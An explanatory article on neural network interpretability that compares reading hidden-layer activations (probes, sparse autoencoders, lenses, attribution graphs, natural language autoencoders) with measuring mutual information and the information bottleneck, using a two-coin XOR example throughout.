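# Reading Activations and Measuring Information: Two Ways to Find Out What a Neural Network's Hidden Layers Encode

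## Hidden layers, bits and probes

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. The network is a program that turns an input (such as a photograph or a sentence) into an output (such as a label or a guess at the next word) through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the kind of steps, and a training procedure then sets the numbers used in them, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors. Nobody specifies what the intermediate results should mean, so researchers have to work that out afterwards, which they do in two main ways. Some interpret the intermediate numbers directly by looking for recognisable properties in them and tracing how those properties affect the output. Others measure, in bits, how much the numbers reveal about the input or about some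 property of it.

### Layers and activations

A neural network processes its input in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, which is the input to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the vector at a hidden layer is that layer's representation of the input.

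Most current chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer, which works slightly differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Its layers add to that vector instead of replacing it:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector and h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn(k) is the contribution of layer k's attention step, which moves information from one token's vector to another's. MLP(k) is the contribution of a small ordinary network that works on each token's vector separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. The residual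 stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Such a vector is easy to print out, but it means very little to a person. A unit occasionally stands for one thing, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a single unit more often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. The leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share units. The survey still treats this as a hypothesis for large language models.

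Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, even though every number in the stream would change. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream, such as the 417th, to mean anything. A coordinate inside the MLP step might, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. This is why researchers who read activations usually look for features, meaning directions in activation space that stand for one recognisable property, and build tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of candidate directions from the activations.

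### Entropy and mutual information

The measuring approach does not require identifying the right coordinates. It uses quantities from information theory, which Shannon (1948) introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as a theory of sending messages over noisy channels.

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Conditional entropy, H(Y|T), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who has the value of another variable T. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

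I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

The mutual information between T and Y is zero when knowing T does not help predict Y, and it equals H(Y) when T determines Y. The definition assumes an observer who can work out the exact probabilities of Y from any value of T, however long the calculation takes.

A toy example, used throughout the comparison, shows the effect of that assumption. The input is two independent fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. The label y is a XOR b, which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Layer A stores the pair (a, b), and Layer B stores (a, a XOR b).

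| a | b | Layer A | Layer B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

There are four equally likely inputs, so the input has 2 bits of entropy. Each layer gives the four inputs four different vectors, so either layer's vector identifies the input exactly and the remaining uncertainty is zero. Both layers therefore have 2 − 0 = 2 bits of mutual information with the input. The label y is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Either vector also determines y, so both layers have 1 − 0 = 1 bit of mutual information with it.

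The two layers look quite different unit by unit. In layer A, seeing either unit alone still leaves a 50–50 guess at y, so each unit holds 0 bits about y and the whole bit is in the combination. In layer B, the second unit is y, but recovering b, which has its own unit in layer A, takes both units. A real network could easily turn layer A into layer B, since a XOR b equals ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), which takes two hidden units and a subtraction.

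The tie between the layers is an instance of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y (written X → Y → Z), then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Computing on a variable can discard information but can't add any. Each layer of a network computes on the layer before, so as depth increases, the total information about the input, or about any label, can only fall or stay level. It stays level when the step is reversible, as it is from A to B. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent upcoming choices, accepts that a deterministic model's hidden states contain no knowledge that was absent from the complete input, and that the thing to study is how the model organises and uses what was there.

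In a transformer, the theorem applies to a whole layer, with the vectors of all the tokens taken together. A single token's vector can gain information with depth, because attention brings in information from other tokens. For example, the starting vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about a river or about money, but the vectors may differ a few layers later.

### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, encountered the difference between total information and convenient information while studying image classifiers. They froze a network's weights and, at each layer, trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the image's class from the activations there. For an activation vector h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are its own weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.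 They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The practice of training small classifiers at every layer largely goes back to their paper. More generally, a probe is any small model trained to predict a chosen property from a frozen network's activations, and that property can also be a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment.

In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way. Yet the data-processing inequality rules out any rise in the information about the class. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks produce computationally useful representations, regardless of what happens to the information content. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain everything the photograph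 does, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

A falling probe error doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned something, though. In the same paper, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small network for recognising handwritten digits.

So far this makes a probe a tool for reading activations. It is also a tool for measuring information, because of the loss that people normally train it on. A probe gives each possible label a probability q(y|t) for each activation vector t. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|t) over examples, taking y as the correct label, so it is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this quantity in two:

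cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y|T). Subtracting both from H(Y) gives

I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

Any probe, good or bad, therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The same paper probes the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, for English part-of-speech tags. The 16 tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits (the maximum for 16 tags would be 4), and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits. So BERT's activations held at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags, or about 94% of their entropy.

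The loss has to come from examples outside the probe's training set. A large enough probe can memorise its training examples, even if their labels are random, and its loss on them would then not give a valid lower bound on the information in the layer. Even with new examples, the figure is an estimate from a finite sample.

How far the true value lies above the floor depends on the probe, as the XOR example shows. A linear probe on layer B only needs a large weight on the second unit to bring its cross-entropy close to zero and the floor close to the full 1 bit. A linear probe on layer A cannot separate the labels. It would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c such that w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both above zero (the two inputs with y = 1), while c and w₁ + w₂ + c are both at or below zero (the two with y = 0). Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which would have to be positive for the first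 pair and zero or negative for the second, so no such weights exist. The probe's lowest possible cross-entropy is 1 bit, which it gets by giving both labels a 50% chance for every input. This puts the floor at 0 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. A probe with a small hidden layer would recover the whole bit, so a poor result from a probe does not by itself show that the information is missing.

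Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. This went against the usual advice to keep probes simple. The reason for that advice is that a linear probe, though a poor estimator of total information, is a decent test of whether a layer has already put a property into a form that a simple calculation can pick up. Another measure, usable information, includes the limits on the probe in its definition.

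Both approaches use probes. A linear probe's weights for a label define a direction in activation space, a candidate feature that a researcher can inspect or remove. The probe's loss gives a number of bits.

### Three questions in one

The question "What does this layer encode?" has at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from using them to answer different versions of it.

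It can mean: what information is present? Mutual information is the answer to that by construction, and layers A and B tie.

It can mean what is easy to extract. In this sense, y is easier to extract from layer B than from the other layer and b is harder, but the answer depends on what counts as easy. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the older probing literature and distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it takes. On this view, ease is a matter of degree. The same information may take much more data, or a much larger probe, to extract from one layer than from another.

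Asking what a layer encodes can also mean asking what the network uses. Suppose the output of the toy network depends only on the second unit of layer B. Any probe could still extract the flip a from layer B, because a has the first unit to itself. But setting that unit to zero would never change the output. The activations alone would not reveal this. One has to examine the later weights, or intervene and observe the effect.

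Large models seem to carry a lot of this unused information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that take both images and text, and asked each for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and the number of objects that the question never mentioned. The main exception was the target's position in the picture. Most of this information seems irrelevant to a "yes" or "no", though Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures what information is available and leaves open whether the model uses it.

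Interventions can partly separate what a probe can decode from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that a probe relied on, and checked which of them the model's output was also sensitive to. Ablating (removing) these shared features flipped the output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of random features or of features that only the probe relied on. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's readout but did not change the model's behaviour.

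Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people would categorise the object.

Which question matters depends on the purpose. Someone worried about private data leaking out of a model may only need to know what information its hidden layers contain and how hard it is to extract, but predicting what the model will do requires knowing which of that information it uses.

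Probing takes computing power, labelled examples and researchers' time. Even linear probes can need a lot of memory. Alain and Bengio note that the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations each, so one probe could take up several gigabytes. They used a random subset of the activations instead.

Another is faithfulness, or how well an account of a layer matches what the network itself computes with it. The last is interpretability, or how well a person can understand and use the result. An account can have either quality without the other. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show that their outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards explanations for being persuasive. Figures in bits have roughly the opposite weakness. "One bit about y" is exactly right for both layer A and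 layer B, but it doesn't show that the place to look in layer B is the second unit.

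## The case for reading activations directly

Researchers who read activations want to know which properties a layer represents and how it arranges them. They also hope to find properties that nobody thought to ask about. Measuring information is little help with this, because a figure in bits describes either the whole input, without showing what the information is about, or a property Y chosen in advance. Probes have the same limitation, because they need examples labelled with the property.

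Reading activations directly helped researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, find a fault in their training data. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns activations into English text. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model began its reply, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found examples with a prompt translated into English and an answer left in the original language. They doubt they could have thought of a question that would have led them to these examples.

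In an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this kind of work to biology. Like an organism, a model has mechanisms that nobody programmed. On that view, it makes sense to look before deciding what to measure.

Looking at whole activation vectors doesn't work, though, because the number of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can only understand a layer if it splits into parts that make sense separately. By the paper's criteria, a person should be able to describe when each part is active, the part's effects on later computation should fit that description, and the parts together should account for much of what the layer does.

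### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious parts to try are the units, also called neurons, and some early results were encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found units in recurrent language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Most units turned out to be harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 units in GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units, or under 2%.

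Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. One dimension can hold two features if both are rare. Let its value be h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each positive when their feature is present and zero otherwise. A later layer can recover x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). The recovery is exact unless both features are present at once, when they partly or fully cancel. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in one of every 10,000 inputs on average.

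Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They built small networks that had to squeeze a list of features x through a smaller number of dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss was the squared error, weighted by feature importance. When the network had five features to store in two dimensions and the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first as opposite pairs like the one above and then in other geometric arrangements. Without the ReLU, it kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

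Each feature in superposition is a direction spread over many units, so each unit takes part in many features. A unit can also acquire several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single unit that is either on or off. The input is one of four equally likely kinds, each followed by a different word. If the unit is on for only one kind, the average uncertainty about the next word is ¾ × log₂3, or about 1.19 bits. If it is on for two kinds, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Training a network to predict the next word therefore favours the unit with two meanings, which is more informative but harder to interpret.

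### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer adds many features together, one has to separate them again. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. It assumes that every activation vector x is approximately a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1), fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active for this input, and b is a constant offset. Since m is larger than the number of units, many different combinations of features could produce the same x. We can solve for the features only by assuming that few of the f values are above zero for any one input.

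The autoencoder has two parts and a loss:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + W_d f, where the columns of W_d are the directions d₁ to dₘ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error in the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes activity, which pushes most f values to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. As a side effect, the penalty also shrinks the values that remain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of the method and describes several alternatives, including TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each feature.

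Stronger algorithms than sparse autoencoders exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is about as simple as the network's own MLP layers, so the network can probably read the features the autoencoder recovers.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-unit MLP of a one-layer transformer. The autoencoders learned dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and the paper examines one with 4,096 features most closely.

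Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't label it. To label a feature, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it at various strengths have in common, and check which output tokens it makes more likely. One of the 4,096 features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature also raised the probability of Arabic characters in the output. No single unit responded specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction had sizeable coefficients on 27 units, and the unit that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so researchers examining the units one at a time would have missed the feature.

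Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. The label has weak support if it only fits a few hand-picked examples, and better support if it predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs, including near misses. They also warn against concluding that a property is absent because its feature is inactive, since a more specialised feature may be active instead. For example, the Arabic feature was often inactive on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active.

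It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues hoped to choose among dictionaries by measuring total information, expecting the best one to describe the data most compactly. But dictionaries with hundreds of active features per input could score better than sparser ones, and the score generally did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead used a combination of inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often features were active, and tests on toy models with known answers. The method still depends partly on human judgement, and Barez and colleagues list variation in dictionaries between training runs among its weaknesses.

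### Reading the XOR layers unit by unit

In the toy example, reading unit by unit labels the units of layer A "a is 1" and "b is 1". It labels the second unit of layer B "the flips differ", which is y. This method therefore locates y in layer B but misses it in layer A, although both layers hold the full bit of information about y.

Someone who reads activations can defend this result by pointing out that nothing in layer A represents y, because the network has not computed y yet, and that the labels correctly describe what is there. The result would mislead only someone who took "no unit for y" to mean "no information about y".

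A sparse autoencoder also fails to find y in layer A, however large its dictionary. Each feature is the ReLU of a weighted sum plus a constant, so it is active on one side of a straight line and fails for the same reason as the linear probe.

The autoencoder can also have trouble with layer B, though this is less obvious. Its training data would be the same for both layers, an even mix of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and only the labels would differ, so it would have no reason to learn different directions for them. With two features, it could return the two units. With three, it could use one feature for "only the first unit is on", one for "only the second" and one for "both", which would still rebuild every vector exactly and would reduce the average penalty from λ to about 0.85λ. But y would then be spread over two features even in layer B. The example is a little unfair to the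 method, since sparse autoencoders are meant for rare features and a, b and y are each present half the time.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks rarely store a property they need the way layer A does, because later layers would have to do extra work to extract it. They call this an intuition, and acknowledge that networks can build nonlinear representations and read them using several layers.

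### Lenses

A transformer already contains one device for turning a vector into words. After the last layer, it rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A lens applies the same step to the vector h at an earlier layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a formula that covers the main versions:

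q = softmax(W_U · norm(Mh + c))

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves h unchanged by setting M to the identity matrix and c to zero. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. According to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may instead rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens therefore learns a separate M and c for each layer, trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's final output distribution. This is in effect a probe whose labels come from the model itself, so nobody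 has to choose a property or annotate examples.

Lens readings have produced some findings that a figure in bits would not reveal. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several. Models refine their predictions gradually from layer to layer. Multilingual models pass through a stage that resembles English before they produce the target language. When a prompt contains false worked examples, the predictions go wrong only after a critical layer.

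The tuned lens has a drawback that follows from its training. Since it has to match the final output, it can skip past the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces M with a matrix of average effects:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

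The derivative measures how much a small change to the vector at token t changes the final vector at token t′, which can be the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions and a thousand prompts. The readout therefore lists words that the activation makes the model more disposed to produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

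The basic version of this lens can only identify things that fit into a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* raises the more fundamental doubt that an average effect over many prompts may differ from the effect in any one of them.

### Attribution graphs

Features and lenses describe one layer at a time. Researchers use transcoders to find out how one feature leads to another. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, using a few labelled features instead of hundreds of tangled units.

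Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They build a graph for a single prompt as follows:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. Whatever it gets wrong on this prompt goes into error nodes, so that the replacement model's output still matches the original's.
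2. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they have for this prompt. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output scores. An effect is the source's activation multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths to the target.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output, and label and group the features that remain.

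The result is an attribution graph, which is a hypothesis about the original model because the transcoder may compute the same output in a different way. For this reason, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, also lets users set features to chosen values and observe how the output changes.

In the XOR example, the network turns layer A into layer B by computing p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), and then y = p − 2q. For the input (1, 1), a and b each add 1 to both p and q, and the constant subtracts 1 from q, so p = 2 and q = 1. Then p contributes +2 to y and q contributes −2, so y = 0. For the input (1, 0), q is inactive and p contributes +1, so y = 1. So p counts the ones, and q cancels the count when there are two. Someone reading these graphs would see how y arises between the two layers, although y has no unit in layer A. They would need the graphs for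 both inputs, because q does not appear in the graph for (1, 0).

### Circuits made of ordinary units

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are approximations, and their error nodes have no labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too soon.

They argue in part that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the wrong vector as the "neurons". An MLP first computes a wide vector of activations, then multiplies it by a matrix to get its output. Earlier work used the output, but only the wide vector's coordinates have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on them.

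Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Given "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to that gap and kept the top k units as the circuit. They then fixed all the other units at their average activations. If the gap remains, the circuit is faithful. They also fixed only the circuit's units at their averages, which should make the gap disappear if the circuit is complete.

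Circuits made from the wide vector were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP outputs. A better method of estimating each unit's contribution, which also treats the nonlinear steps as frozen, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. With this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 units with a large influence, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. A language model had earlier proposed 20 descriptions for each unit, and the researchers kept the one from which a second model could best predict the unit's activations. The 23 units fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that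 Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model, and changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer.

This is good evidence that finding a small circuit doesn't require a learned dictionary, but weaker evidence that units are easy to read. A unit can matter for a task and still respond to other things. For example, one unit in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The result also concerns the inside of the MLP. In the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special status, readers still need a dictionary, a lens or some other way to choose directions.

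### Descriptions in words

Lenses and dictionaries express a vector as a weighted list of items from a fixed vocabulary, which consists of tokens for a lens and features for a dictionary. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe a vector in ordinary sentences.

One kind answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and fine-tune it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt gives the layer number, then some placeholder tokens, then a question such as whether the text is positive. After an early layer of the oracle, they add the activation v to the vector h at a placeholder, scaled to match its length:

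h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training data, about a million examples, come from three kinds of task:

- questions about a hidden instruction that the model under study had received, such as what tone it was to adopt
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, for example whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens of text that came just before or after the activations, which needs no human labels

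Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle can go beyond these tasks by trying it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared nowhere in the text, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. It identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Adding more varied training tasks generally improved the results.

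An oracle still needs a question, and a question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do without one. They consist of two language models, both initialised from the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives one activation vector h, from one token at one layer, in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
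- The reconstructor receives only the description. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, plus a learned linear map that turns its last vector into a guess ĥ at the original activation.

Training aims to minimise the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The idea is that if the vector can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of what the vector contains. As with a sparse autoencoder, training requires no labels, but the bottleneck is text instead of a short list of active features.

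The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and true activations as targets. The verbaliser is harder to train because it outputs discrete words, and gradients cannot pass back through the selection of those words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. In their openly released versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². The update makes the better descriptions in the group more likely, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point.

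That starting point matters because nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even to be about the activation. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be attending to there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to reconstruct the activations from the summaries.

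They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean gives a score of 0, and a perfect score is 1. The warm start on summaries typically reached 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8. A description that scores 0.7 leaves 30% of the error that guessing the mean would leave. That doesn't mean it captures 70% of the information, because squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. A description could omit a property stored in a direction with little variation and score almost as well.

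The researchers also checked for a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one test, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%.

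Other groups have since used the recipe on open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a version for Qwen3-8B. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with four models from three families. They applied the method to the difference between a secret-word model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

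Descriptions often contain false details about the input text, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that the publicly released versions largely summarise their input. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

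The XOR layers illustrate both the promise of verbalisers and the objection to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a verbaliser may recover information that a layer stores nonlinearly, which sparse autoencoders and linear probes can miss. Given a vector from layer A, a good verbaliser could correctly write that the flips differ. But it could do so by reading a and b and computing the XOR itself, and it could write the same sentence about layer B. The training objective would not separate the two cases, because a capable reconstructor could rebuild the vector from either layer exactly from "The first flip is 1 and the second is 0". A verbaliser powerful enough to find y in layer A therefore cannot be relied on to show that only layer B has a unit for it.

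## The case for measuring mutual information

Every method of reading activations starts by choosing which parts of a layer to read, such as units, dictionary features or the directions a lens picks out. A poor choice can hide something the layer contains, as when the sparse autoencoder failed to find y in layer A of the XOR example. Measuring mutual information avoids this choice because it takes the layer as a whole. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats each layer as a single variable T and measures how many bits it holds about the input X and the label Y.

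Their main reason is that mutual information stays the same under any reversible change. For any reversible functions f and g,

I(X;T) = I(f(X);g(T))

Rotating a layer, shuffling its units, or re-encoding it in a complicated nonlinear way doesn't change its mutual information with y, as long as the transformation can be reversed. The measure therefore includes information that a layer spreads over many units or stores nonlinearly, such as the full bit that layer A carries about y.

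Bits also give a common scale, so researchers can plot a layer with 12 units on the same graph as one with 5,000, or two models with different designs.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby go further and argue that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless. They trained 50 networks on one task from different random starting weights. The mutual information in the networks' layers changed in similar ways during training and ended at similar values, which suggested to them that a huge number of different networks solve the task about equally well. What one neuron does may then be an accident of its network's starting weights. This is a good argument for someone who wants a general theory of learning, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why one particular model misbehaves.

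### The information bottleneck

Scoring a representation by two amounts of information is an older idea than modern deep learning. Shannon deliberately left the question of which information matters out of his theory. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed that information in X is relevant if it helps predict a second variable, Y. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the words spoken, a transcript keeps everything relevant in far fewer bits than the sound wave. If Y is instead the speaker's identity, different parts of the recording are relevant.

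A good summary T of X is short but still says a lot about Y. The method looks for the summary that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

Here β is the number of bits about the input that one is willing to keep in order to gain one bit about Y. When β is zero, the best summary is a constant, which holds no information. As β grows, the best summary becomes more detailed.

The XOR example has three obvious candidates:

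| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y alone | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Layer A or layer B | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |

Keeping y alone is always better than either layer, since each layer holds a second bit that doesn't help predict y. It is also better than the constant whenever β is above 1. By this standard, the ideal last hidden layer would encode only whether the flips differ.

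### The information plane

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to neural networks. Each layer is a point on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. By the data-processing inequality, a deeper layer can never be to the right of or above an earlier one. The best possible summaries form a curve that no layer can be above. In the XOR example, the curve goes straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is flat after that. Layers A and B are both at (2, 1), one bit to the right of the corner.

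It isn't obvious why a network should get rid of information that does no harm. Tishby and Zaslavsky's answer is that it helps with generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training set. With n training examples, the worst-case error in estimating I(T;Y) grows in proportion to

K·|Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of possible labels and K is the effective number of different values that T can take, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit about the input doubles K, and it takes four times as many examples to bring the error back down. The raw input therefore has the most information about the label and the weakest guarantee. But this is a bound on the worst case, so a network that compresses very little might still generalise well.

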